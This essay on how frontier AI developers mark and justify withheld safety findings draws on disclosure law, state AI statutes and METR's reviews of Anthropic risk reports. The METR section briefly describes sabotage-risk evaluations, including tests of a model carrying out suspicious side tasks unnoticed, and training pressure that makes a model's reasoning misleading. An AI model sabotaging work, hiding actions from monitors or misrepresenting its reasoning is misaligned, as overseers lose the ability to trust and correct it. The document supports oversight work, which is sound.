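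Their second experiment, with 1,104 participants, is closer to the choice between silent and open withholding. The missing rating was for trustworthiness, which ranged from 51 to 99 among doctors in the region. Some participants saw a profile with no row for trustworthiness, others saw a blank box, and the rest saw a box containing either "Doctor did not provide" or "Doctor refused to provide". People who saw no row or a blank box were about as likely to choose the doctor as people who saw a middling score of 75. The likelihood was lower with "did not provide" and lower again with "refused to provide". Refusing was still better for the doctor than disclosing a score of 52. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated their likelihood of choosing the doctor at 49 after a refusal and 35 after the bad score.

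People can react much more harshly to an explicit refusal when the question is personal. In *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (2016), John, Barasz and Norton report seven experiments on people who withhold information about themselves. In one, described in Business Insider's *There's a simple but counterintuitive way to get everyone from potential employers*, participants chose between two possible dates based on a questionnaire about five kinds of unsavoury behaviour. One date answered every question, and the other chose not to answer two. Overall, 79% preferred the person who answered everything. Vedantam (2016) reports another experiment, which included a question about hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. In it, 64% chose someone who gave the worst possible answers over someone who declined to answer.

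In a hiring version, reported by Discover, 89% of participants preferred a candidate who admitted to getting an F over one who refused to disclose their lowest grade. Unraveling can't explain this, because the candidate who refused can't have done worse than an F, and an employer who cared only about grades would have no reason to prefer the one with the F. The refusal must have counted against the candidate. Baum and Critcher, summarising the research, say that people who refuse to answer a direct question seem less trustworthy. The Harvard Gazette (2016) reports that participants preferred the person who confessed even after learning that the other person had been hiding something less unpleasant.

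These results suggest that people judge a refusal to disclose more harshly than they should, and silence less harshly. If a developer says nothing about the biology finding, most readers will probably treat the model as roughly average. If it announces that it is withholding a result, they may trust it less than if they had seen the result. A developer that cares only about its reputation will therefore prefer silence, and a voluntary system of notices would penalise the developers that join it. Sah and Read also found that participants assumed the worst only when the refusal was conspicuous and they could compare several doctors side by side. A developer could face the same reaction if its notice appears next to rivals' reports that look complete.

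Baum and Critcher's distinction between active non-disclosure (refusing to answer a direct question) and passive non-disclosure (never raising the subject) helps explain the difference. Silent withholding is passive, but it becomes active if a legislator asks about the missing result and the developer refuses to answer. An announced omission falls in between, because the developer says, before anyone asks, that it is withholding something. The announcement makes the omission conspicuous but is also honest, and neither John and colleagues nor Sah and Read tested which effect is stronger.

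The experiments may also exaggerate the harm a notice does, because the doctors and dates gave no reason for refusing. People may react differently to "we removed this because it could help someone make a weapon". The closest evidence comes from the group that Sah and Read told about a random removal. These participants knew that the gap had nothing to do with the doctor's quality, and their average estimate was only slightly below the city averages. This is roughly what the worked example predicts when readers have good grounds to believe a reason that is unrelated to severity. But the participants heard the reason from researchers who had no stake in the answer, whereas a developer would be vouching for itself. Another reason for caution is that Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Business School studies* (2015) reports the work on personal disclosure alongside a second study in which sharing information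 hurt businesses.

### The Glomar response

In 1974, the CIA used a ship called the Hughes Glomar Explorer to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. The agency later tried to persuade news organisations not to publish the story. Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, requested its records of those efforts under the Freedom of Information Act, and the CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that any existed. Lawyers now call this kind of reply a Glomar response. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted that an agency might be entitled to give such a response, but it required the CIA to explain its position in public as fully as it could before a judge considered any secret evidence.

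A Glomar response, in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that records exist, protects a secret only if the agency also gives it when it has nothing to hide. If the agency says "we have no such records" whenever that is true, its refusal reveals that the records exist. In the same way, a notice of withholding reveals that a model is dangerous if the developer issues such notices only for dangerous models.

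A government can publish a general rule permitting these replies even when it can't explain a particular one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a state with such a rule admits it may sometimes act on secret grounds, so its citizens can argue about when it should.

A frontier developer could use a Glomar response for questions about particular tasks. If a journalist asked whether its model could help with a named pathogen, it would neither confirm nor deny, whatever its tests had found. It could not give even truthful reassurance, because if it ever said "our model gave no help with that one", its next refusal would suggest that the model had helped. It would also have to adopt the practice early. If it reported "no meaningful help" for three models and then refused to comment on the fourth, attackers would infer that the fourth could help them.

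Refusing to confirm or deny is a poor substitute for a notice about the general risk. The public doesn't need to know which pathogen a test involved, but it does need to know whether a report leaves out results that bear on public safety. If a developer refused to confirm or deny that it had left anything out, this would be close to silent withholding, except that readers would know not to rely on its reports.

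### Rules, dates and wording

A developer can avoid revealing anything about a particular finding by announcing only its rule for withholding. A yearly total of omissions gives readers more information, but a small total can reveal too much. If the total for biology were zero for three years and then one, attackers would know that something had changed and roughly when.

Reporting the total in bands reduces this problem. American companies already do this with national security letters, which are secret government demands for customer records. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 lets a company publish the number it has received only as a range, such as 0 to 499. Because the range starts at zero, a reader can't tell whether the company has received any. A developer that used bands starting at zero would have the same protection, but the public would no longer know whether it had ever withheld a biology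 finding. Since the public has a strong claim to know this, a developer should use bands only when announcing each omission would itself help an attacker.

Fixed reporting dates stop attackers from learning anything from the timing of a notice. If a developer publishes an unscheduled notice two days after finishing a round of biology tests, people can guess what prompted it, but they can't if a notice comes with every model release. Tying notices to releases also informs the public sooner than a quarterly schedule would.

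Uniform wording also keeps the text of a notice from revealing how severe a finding is. The developer could state in every report that it removes the tasks, methods and detailed scores from all its biology tests, including those its model failed. In the worked example, if the developer withholds these details for mild and severe findings alike, a notice again implies only the average severity of 50, even though the reason for withholding is misuse.

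The drawback of uniform wording is that the public learns no more from it than attackers do. A family living near a laboratory can't tell from a standard paragraph whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's. The developer should therefore publish a separate overall risk rating that takes the withheld results into account. OpenAI's High ratings, for example, let readers see the general level of danger without the tests behind it. The developer then decides how much the public should know about the severity, instead of letting people guess from changes in the wording of its notices. If the overall rating would help attackers, the developer should say so and give the rating to outside reviewers instead.

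Uniform wording could also encourage a developer to withhold too much. The developer would have to redact harmless results along with dangerous ones, or the dangerous ones would stand out. Readers lose fairly little without the details of a harmless test, but they lose more without its conclusion. So the standard redaction should be as narrow as the developer can make it.

### Announcing a flaw before describing it

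Computer security researchers face a similar problem when they find a flaw in someone else's software. If they publish it immediately, criminals can use it before the maker fixes it, but if they say nothing, the maker may delay the fix and users won't know they are at risk. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker fixes it in time, the team waits until 30 days after the fix so that users can install the update.

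In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing each flaw much earlier. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the name of the company or project that received the report, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days end. It leaves out technical details that would help anyone find the flaw. The team hoped in particular to help companies that build other people's code into their own products, which can prepare for a fix if they know one is coming.

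Project Zero's announcements are second-order publicity with a deadline. They give little away because the team routinely announces the flaws it reports, so an announcement does not suggest that a flaw is unusually severe. Large programs also always contain undiscovered flaws, so a criminal learns little from hearing that a popular operating system has another one. The team acknowledged that the announcements could bring some software makers unwelcome attention but went ahead with the trial.

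A frontier developer could do something similar with the biology finding. Soon after confirming it, and in any case before releasing the model, it could publish the model's name, the kind of risk, and the dates on which it confirmed the result and will decide what else to publish. Setting the announcement's deadline in advance would make it harder for managers to delay it for convenience.

Two differences make the policy harder to copy. First, Project Zero mostly announces other organisations' flaws, so it has less reason to keep quiet than a developer announcing its own. Second, a software flaw becomes much less dangerous once users have installed the fix, but no update makes a dangerous biological method safe to publish. The developer can therefore only set a deadline for reviewing its decision and announcing that it has done so.

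## Rules that make companies mark and explain what they leave out

Project Zero wrote its own disclosure rules and can drop them at any time. A law binds all competitors at once, which removes much of the disadvantage an open company has against a rival that stays silent. For decades, US law has required chemical makers to mark and explain what they leave out, and three states have now passed similar laws for frontier AI developers.

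### Safety sheets, generic names and lists of withheld documents

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires makers of hazardous chemicals to supply a safety data sheet with their products, listing the ingredients and describing the hazards to workers. Under OSHA's Hazard Communication Standard, 29 CFR 1910.1200, a maker may leave out an ingredient's identity or exact percentage as a trade secret, on several conditions. It must be able to support the trade secret claim, state on the sheet that it is withholding the information, and still describe the ingredient's properties and effects there.

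The maker must also give the missing information to people who need it for health reasons. If a doctor or nurse needs an ingredient's identity to treat a patient in an emergency, the maker must disclose it immediately and can ask for a confidentiality agreement only afterwards. In other cases, a health professional, worker or workers' representative must explain the need in writing and agree to keep the information secret. A maker that refuses must give its reasons in writing within 30 days, with evidence that the information is a trade secret.

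The sheet therefore makes public that information is being withheld, why, and under what rule. It also includes the information that matters most to workers, who can protect themselves from a solvent without knowing its name if they know it damages the liver. The biology finding is harder to divide because the hazard is what the test discovered, but a developer can still disclose the kind of danger without the task or the method.

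OSHA has had to tighten this rule. In *United Steelworkers v. Auchter* (1985), a federal appeals court told it not to protect chemical identities that competitors could readily discover by analysing the product, and to give workers as well as health professionals access to withheld identities. In 2024 OSHA added a fixed list of ranges, such as 10% to 30%, for makers to use when they withhold a chemical's exact percentage. Both changes would suit AI rules. A developer has a weak trade secret claim over a test result that any rival could reproduce, and a fixed scale would stop developers from describing a risk so broadly that readers learn nothing.

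The Toxic Substances Control Act covers chemicals more generally. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps a public inventory of the substances that companies make or import, and a company can ask it to keep a substance's identity confidential. Since 2016 the company has had to supply a generic name, such as "substituted aromatic amine", that describes the chemical's structure as specifically as practicable without revealing the features that need protection. Protection normally lapses after ten years unless the company renews and justifies its claim.

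The public learns from the inventory that a secret exists and roughly what it concerns, but only the company and the EPA know the precise identity. The rule for generic names also helps answer a question Pozen left open, how specifically to describe a secret, by requiring the company to be as specific as it can without giving the secret away. A developer following the same rule would write "a test of whether the model helps people produce a pathogen" rather than "a biological test", unless the longer description would help attackers.

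Federal agencies have a similar duty under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency that releases a document with passages removed must show how much it deleted and which exemption it relied on, unless doing so would harm an interest the exemption protects. If the requester sues, the agency usually has to produce a Vaughn index, which lists the withheld documents or passages and justifies each omission.

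The index takes its name from *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had asked the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how other agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused and gave the court little more than a general assurance that the documents were exempt. The appeals court recognised that Vaughn could hardly dispute this without reading the documents, so the judge would have to go through them without his help. It ordered the government to itemise the material and match each claimed exemption to the part it covered.

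An agency that must match its reasons to specific passages can't use one good reason to withhold passages it has only weak reasons to withhold. If one page of a 40-page report would help an attacker, the agency needs another reason to withhold the other 39. For each item, the index makes public the fact that it was withheld, the reason and the rule the agency relied on, while the text stays secret unless the judge orders its release. But the index helps only people who know enough to request a document and can afford to sue.

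### California's redaction clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

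A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one of several ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

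The redaction clause applies to documents that a developer publishes to comply with these duties. The developer may make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction", but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

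This list of grounds is closed, unlike Anthropic's, which is open-ended and includes contracts and individual privacy. A developer in California can't redact a result merely because it is embarrassing or unconfirmed, or because it promised a business partner to keep it secret. Andrea Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that developers often use information licensed from other companies under non-disclosure agreements, while the clause protects only the developer's own trade secrets. A developer could argue that it must protect a partner's secrets to comply with other laws, but she thinks it is unclear how much redaction that would justify. The developer may breach its contracts if it redacts too little or have to pay a penalty if it redacts too much.

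The duty to describe a redaction's "character" is the most useful part of the clause, because readers need to know what kind of thing is missing. SB 53 doesn't define the word, but a natural reading is that the developer should name the subject of what it removed. "We removed the results of one biological test" would then comply, while "we removed some text" would not. On that reading, the "Appendix redacted" entry in Anthropic's February risk report, with its footnote about public safety, would justify the redaction without describing its character. The clause would apply to that entry only if Anthropic published the report to comply with SB 53, which is unclear because Anthropic's own policy also required the report.

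The clause also leaves it unclear whether a developer can describe all its redactions together. It refers to "the redaction" in the singular, which suggests that each one needs its own description. But a developer could argue that one paragraph explaining that it removed dangerous details and trade secrets covers them all. Readers of such a paragraph can't tell which reason applies to which gap, as they could with a Vaughn index.

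The qualifier "to the extent permitted" resembles the exception in the Freedom of Information Act. Some exception is necessary because a description of a redaction can itself help attackers. But the developer decides, at least at first, how vague to be. A developer that took an extreme reading could conclude that the concerns permit no description at all and delete a passage without leaving a trace. The better reading is that the qualifier limits how much the description reveals, but developers must still give one, because a bare note that something is missing will rarely help an attacker. A legislature could settle the matter by requiring developers to mark the place of every redaction and applying the qualifier only to the explanation.

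Keeping the original for five years lets people compare the public version with it, for instance if the state's attorney general sues. But the clause gives no official or outside expert a right to see the original. A biological method may also stay dangerous for decades, so the developer may destroy the text after five years, before anyone can safely publish it.

So for each redaction, SB 53 lets the public know that the company withheld something, the general reason and the rule that allows it. The company can keep the content secret, and the law does not require anyone outside the company to have seen it.

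### What stays outside the clause

The law's biggest gap comes from the word "summaries", because a developer can leave something out of a summary without redacting it. Suppose the biology finding is on page 60 of the developer's full internal assessment. If the developer publishes that assessment with page 60 blacked out, it has to describe the redaction. If it instead publishes a two-page summary that never mentions the test, the clause arguably does not apply. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the legislature dropped testing disclosure requirements that had appeared in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

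Two other provisions partly fill this gap. Developers must summarise the results of the risk assessments in the transparency report, so a summary that omits the most important result may not comply. SB 53 also forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, which clearly covers denial, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

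SB 53's ban on misleading statements may not cover silence. US securities law has a similar ban, and in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024) the Supreme Court held that it covers half-truths but not pure omissions. If a child eats a whole cake, the Court explained, telling his parents that he had dessert is a half-truth, while telling them nothing is a pure omission. Courts need not read SB 53 the same way, but the distinction would fit its wording, which also refers to statements. A report that never mentions biology might then be lawful under this provision, while one that described several reassuring biology tests and left out the alarming one would be a half-truth.

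SB 53 also misses findings that never reach a public document. The transparency report covers only assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework, so it can omit a researcher's informal experiment. The report is also required only when the developer makes a model available to outsiders, so the developer need not publish one for a model that only its own staff use.

Suppose a large developer makes the biology finding in March, lets its staff use the model from April and releases it in September. In March it has nothing to report. SB 53 requires it to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a test result that shows a dangerous ability is not one. Critical safety incidents are events such as a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that raises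 the risk.

From April, the developer must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model, normally every three months. That summary is confidential, and it might leave out the biology finding if the developer thinks its own staff are unlikely to misuse the model. The public has no legal right to learn anything until September. By then the model is on sale. Pozen would say the secret stayed deep while people could still have influenced the decision to release it.

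SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk and whistleblower reports from California's Public Records Act, so Californians can't get them through a records request. Martinez thinks that developers presumably can't redact what they send to the government, because the redaction clause covers only published documents, and that this puts their partners' trade secrets at risk. The risk seems modest for the internal-use summaries, since the developer writes them and can leave out technical details the Office doesn't need.

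The exemption is itself an example of second-order publicity. California's constitution requires legislators who limit public access to official records to state the interest they are protecting and why it needs protection, so the last section of SB 53 explains that these reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Anyone can read and dispute that explanation. From January 2027 the Office must also publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The public therefore knows that the state keeps these reports secret, why it does so and something about their overall contents, though not whether a particular developer has reported anything.

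Employees provide another check. A developer may not punish staff who assess or manage critical safety risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A tester who knew that the company had hidden the biology finding might be able to use this protection. It does not cover telling a newspaper, so a report would make the secret shallower without necessarily making it public.

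SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a national laboratory tested a model under a contract that forbade the developer to mention the test, the contract would probably override the duty to describe the omission, and readers would have no way of knowing.

The penalties are small by the industry's standards. Only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to describe its redactions but faces no fine under the Act for ignoring it.

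### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York passed a frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and rewrote it before it took effect. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The earlier text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, would have required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The current redaction clause, printed in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), is almost word for word California's and requires developers to keep the unredacted material for only five years. Anyone who wants to check the redactions in an old report on a model still in use may therefore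 find that the unredacted version no longer exists.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains the same redaction clause but adds an audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it is complying with the section that contains the clause. The auditor must have access to the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

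In Illinois, a developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and can limit note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the audit report with a summary of the findings, and sends the same redacted copy to the state. The public therefore learns that an outsider has seen the secret content, but state officials have no clear right to see it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code that makers of general-purpose AI models can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety applies only to the most advanced models. Signatories send their unredacted safety framework to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. They also send it a report on each model with all the test results relevant to its risks, including at least five random samples of inputs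 and outputs from each relevant test. They may redact this report only if national security laws require it.

The table compares the four sets of rules.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Published July 2025 |
| **Grounds for leaving things out of public documents** | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Same | Same | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
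| **Must the developer describe each redaction to the public?** | Yes, "to the extent permitted" | Same | Same | No |
| **How long it keeps the original** | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years, or longer for audit reports | At least 5 years for incident records |
| **Who sees the unredacted version** | Nobody by right | Nobody by right | The yearly auditor | The AI Office |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident to officials** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
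| **Can the public request incident reports?** | No | No | No | The Code gives no such right |
| **Risk from internal use** | Confidential summary, normally every 3 months | Same | Same | Covered in reports to the AI Office |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | Set by the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

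Of these rules, the EU's give officials the most information and the public the least. Signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports only "as necessary", and the Code does not require them to mark what they removed. The AI Office would learn of the biology finding at about the time of release, or possibly up to 15 business days later if the developer first sent an interim report. A hospital worker in Lyon might never learn that anything was missing. The rule that allows withholding is public and a regulator can see the content, but developers don't have to tell the people at risk that they withheld something or why.

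California makes developers tell the public when they redact something, but no official receives the missing text. Californians can ask about a redaction but have no right to the answer without going to court. In Europe, the regulator has the missing information, but companies don't have to mark what they leave out, so the public doesn't know what to ask about. Each approach would be stronger with the other's rule added.

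The Code does more than the American laws to protect outsiders who discover a risk. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish a procedure under which they can't block an evaluator from publishing findings for more than 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase the risk or a similar exception applies. If an evaluator working under these terms discovered the biology finding, the developer could delay publication, perhaps for a long time, but it would have to justify the delay to the evaluator, who would already know the finding.

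The European Commission can now enforce the AI Act duties that the Code is based on. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, with an extra year for older models. A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way.

The American laws are also likely to change. New York lets the office that administers the RAISE Act consider additional reporting or publication requirements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). From January 2028 that office must publish a yearly report that includes recommended changes to the law, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). The report would be a natural place to point out if developers are marking few redactions and leaving a great deal out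 of their summaries.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is stricter than California's law in promising to disclose every redaction, without the qualifier "to the extent permitted", but looser in only aiming to justify redactions, while the law requires a description. A developer that followed both would always disclose that it had redacted something and would explain the redaction as fully as it safely could, which is close to what Thompson's standard requires. Under the policy, the public learns that information was withheld and under what rule, and sometimes gets a useful reason. Some outside reviewers also see the redacted content.

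Like the law, the policy covers what a company redacts from a report but not what it leaves out while writing it. Anthropic partly addressed this weakness by using a model to look for omissions in its August 2026 report.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests for major deployments, the results for each type of dangerous ability it tracks, and its reasons for releasing the model. It may redact or summarise this information where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety, but it does not promise to mark or explain individual omissions. Readers know the general rule and can see the overall risk rating, but they may not know when something has been withheld. Under this framework, OpenAI could withhold the biology finding with or without saying so.

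The disclosure provisions in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, mainly concern governments. If a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share information with the appropriate authorities. That information may include test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality. The framework has no rule for marking redactions in what Google publishes. Readers can learn from it that Google may tell officials about some dangers, but not when it has done so.

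A developer can rewrite a voluntary promise, but SB 53 gives some of these promises legal force. A large developer can be fined for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A promise to mark redactions would therefore be enforceable if it were in that framework. If it appeared only in a separate voluntary policy, the state would have to argue that breaking it had made some statement misleading.

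This arrangement may discourage developers from promising much, because a company that commits to marking every omission takes on a legal risk that a company with a vague framework avoids. New York's version requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject on a list, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. But neither state's list includes redaction, so a framework could be detailed without covering it.

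A short addition to these laws would close most of the gap between redacting and summarising. They could require each transparency report to state whether the developer left out any result that bears on catastrophic risk and, if so, to describe that result in the same way as a redaction. If every report had to include this statement, its presence would disclose nothing, and uniform wording would limit what the answer revealed. A developer could no longer hide the biology finding by leaving a test out of a summary. It would have to publish a false statement, which all three state laws already forbid.

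## Checking that the stated reason is the real one

A law against false statements deters a developer only if somebody can find out that a statement is false. Suppose a developer fills a gap in its report with the words "removed for public safety". A developer would write this whether it was hiding a dangerous laboratory method or a badly run test. Readers can't compare the words with the missing text, so the stated reason is weak evidence by itself. The developer also controls the evidence that could prove the stated reason false, which was Sagar's objection to trusting governments about their secrets.

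An outside reviewer who reads the full text can check whether the missing passage is the kind of material the company says it is and, if they know the field, judge whether publishing it would do the harm the company describes. It is harder to find out whether the company removed the passage to prevent that harm. The biology finding is dangerous to publish and also bad for business, so the company could cite the danger truthfully while acting to protect its business. The reviewer can get some evidence by comparing what the company removed with what it left in. If it published equally sensitive details wherever the results were reassuring, danger to the public was probably not why it removed the others.

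A reviewer's approval is stronger evidence that a stated reason is real if the reviewer catches more of the false ones. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 notices give a false reason and that reviewers approve every genuine one. A reviewer who catches four out of five false reasons will approve 760 notices, of which 60, or about 8%, are false. A reviewer who catches only one in five will approve 940, of which 240, or about 26%, are false. Readers can't observe these rates directly, but they can look at what a reviewer has objected to in the past.

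### METR's four criteria

In 2025 Anthropic gave METR this role for a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own will help to bring about a later catastrophe. The report covered two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR received it with and without the redactions, and Anthropic asked it to comment on them in public. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers used four criteria:

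1. Scope: what kinds of information the company removed, and how much.
2. Justification: whether the reviewers agree with the reasons the company gave in public.
3. Balance: whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
4. Materiality: whether any of the missing text bears on the reviewers' own disagreements with the report.

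Justification is the direct test of the stated reason, but a true reason may not be good enough. A company might correctly call a sentence commercially sensitive even though its commercial value is tiny and the public badly needs it. The balancing test is meant to catch such cases. Materiality is about whether a redaction covers a weak step in the company's argument.

METR found the 2025 redactions fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic gave two reasons for them, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the missing text fit those reasons and judged the redactions justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction in place, which only someone with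 both the redacted and unredacted versions could do. This gives readers some assurance that Anthropic made no unmarked cuts.

Anthropic had removed the information it used to rule out dramatic differences in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR asked for one addition, a public summary of this information, because its own view of the models relied partly on it. The final version states that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) went into Opus 4, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differs. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the estimate and the details themselves.

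METR had more complaints about Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), the sabotage report contained five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. Four footnotes cited intellectual property, but METR found that one of these passages contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. The fifth cited public safety, and METR would have preferred the wording "public safety and operational security". METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside.

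A wrong label can matter even when the company has a good reason for the redaction. California's law lets developers redact trade secrets, but a commercially sensitive fact is not always a trade secret. Readers also use the label to infer what kind of information is missing. "Public safety" suggests a danger to them, while "operational security" suggests the company is also protecting its own defences.

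METR published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, one of the version it first received on 11 February and one of the revised version of 3 March. METR recommends the first review, so readers can see which problems it raised before Anthropic responded.

METR did not find a redaction that lacked a legitimate reason in either sabotage report. Its willingness to correct a footnote is some evidence that it would have objected to something worse. But these are two reports from one company that volunteered its redactions for inspection, so they are weak evidence of how often other developers' reasons are false.

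### Information that never reached the report

A reviewer who compares two versions of a document can't judge omissions common to both. METR acknowledges this limit in its March review. Anthropic had told METR things in private correspondence that do not appear in the report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each of them.

METR did publish some of this information. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, though staff had made a basic check of those by hand. Anthropic also admitted that a test of how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than it had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more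 inclined to expect errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR also marks where private information led it to drop a criticism, so readers know there is evidence they haven't seen.

METR's later review of the February 2026 Risk Report shows that much can go wrong in a document for reasons other than redaction. The review covered the section on automated research, which argues that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by taking over scientific research. METR lists five redacted passages among its evidence, but they came from the earlier sabotage report. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in the Risk Report.

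The problem was in Anthropic's summary of its main evidence, a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given answers suggesting that it might, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR counted this as a significant issue because Anthropic had treated a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote a second version of the review, expecting Anthropic to correct its report.

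METR did not review the same report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked expertise in those fields. It also did not comment on the appendix that Anthropic had redacted for public safety, so readers can't infer anything about that redaction from METR's approval of others. A developer would need a reader who knows biosecurity, such as SecureBio, for the biology finding.

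Direct questions are a better way to find out what a document omits. In 2025 METR gave Anthropic a list of statements to confirm or deny, including that Anthropic had not withheld anything researchers would consider essential for assessing the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. A company hiding such information would have to lie to confirm that statement.

METR can't publish Anthropic's answers, but it did describe following up on one. It had asked about training pressure on the model's written reasoning, which can make that reasoning a misleading guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. To check for misrepresentation, METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's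 answers. It had done only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

### Who controls the reviewer

Anthropic chose to show METR these reports, and it could have chosen a more lenient reader or none at all. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, can request an external review of the risk reports but had not done so for the one published in August 2026. A review would be more independent if the trust requested it and picked the reviewer, because the managers who wrote the report would have no say in either decision.

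Payment is another worry, since a reviewer who depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. But an unpaid reviewer can depend on the company too, because they have nothing to review unless it cooperates.

Anthropic also reviewed METR's reports on it before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. METR considered this reasonable in 2025 because the material was so sensitive, and understood the purpose to be preventing leaks, not approving conclusions. In 2026 Anthropic also had a general right to veto the reports. METR says this was because the two were still piloting the process, and that it wants companies to control only redactions in future. The table compares these terms with those in a later METR report on four companies.

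| | Sabotage review, October 2025 | Sabotage review, March 2026 | Automated research review, May 2026 | Four-company report, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company's power over the text** | Check for confidential information | Removal of sensitive information, plus a general veto | Same as March | Removal of its own non-public information, but no right to approve the report |
| **What changed as a result** | Nothing | METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic trained the model | Nothing | Companies removed some supporting details, often without a note |
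| **What METR could say if the company stopped the review** | Not stated | That a review had been under way | Same as March | Nothing, if the company left early enough |

A veto does not make published approving reviews less reliable, as long as the reviewer writes the same thing whether or not the company can block it. But a veto can hide critical reviews. If Anthropic had blocked one, the public would have seen nothing. However, METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people could have noticed that the review never came out and asked why. A blocked review would therefore have been a shallow secret rather than a deep one.

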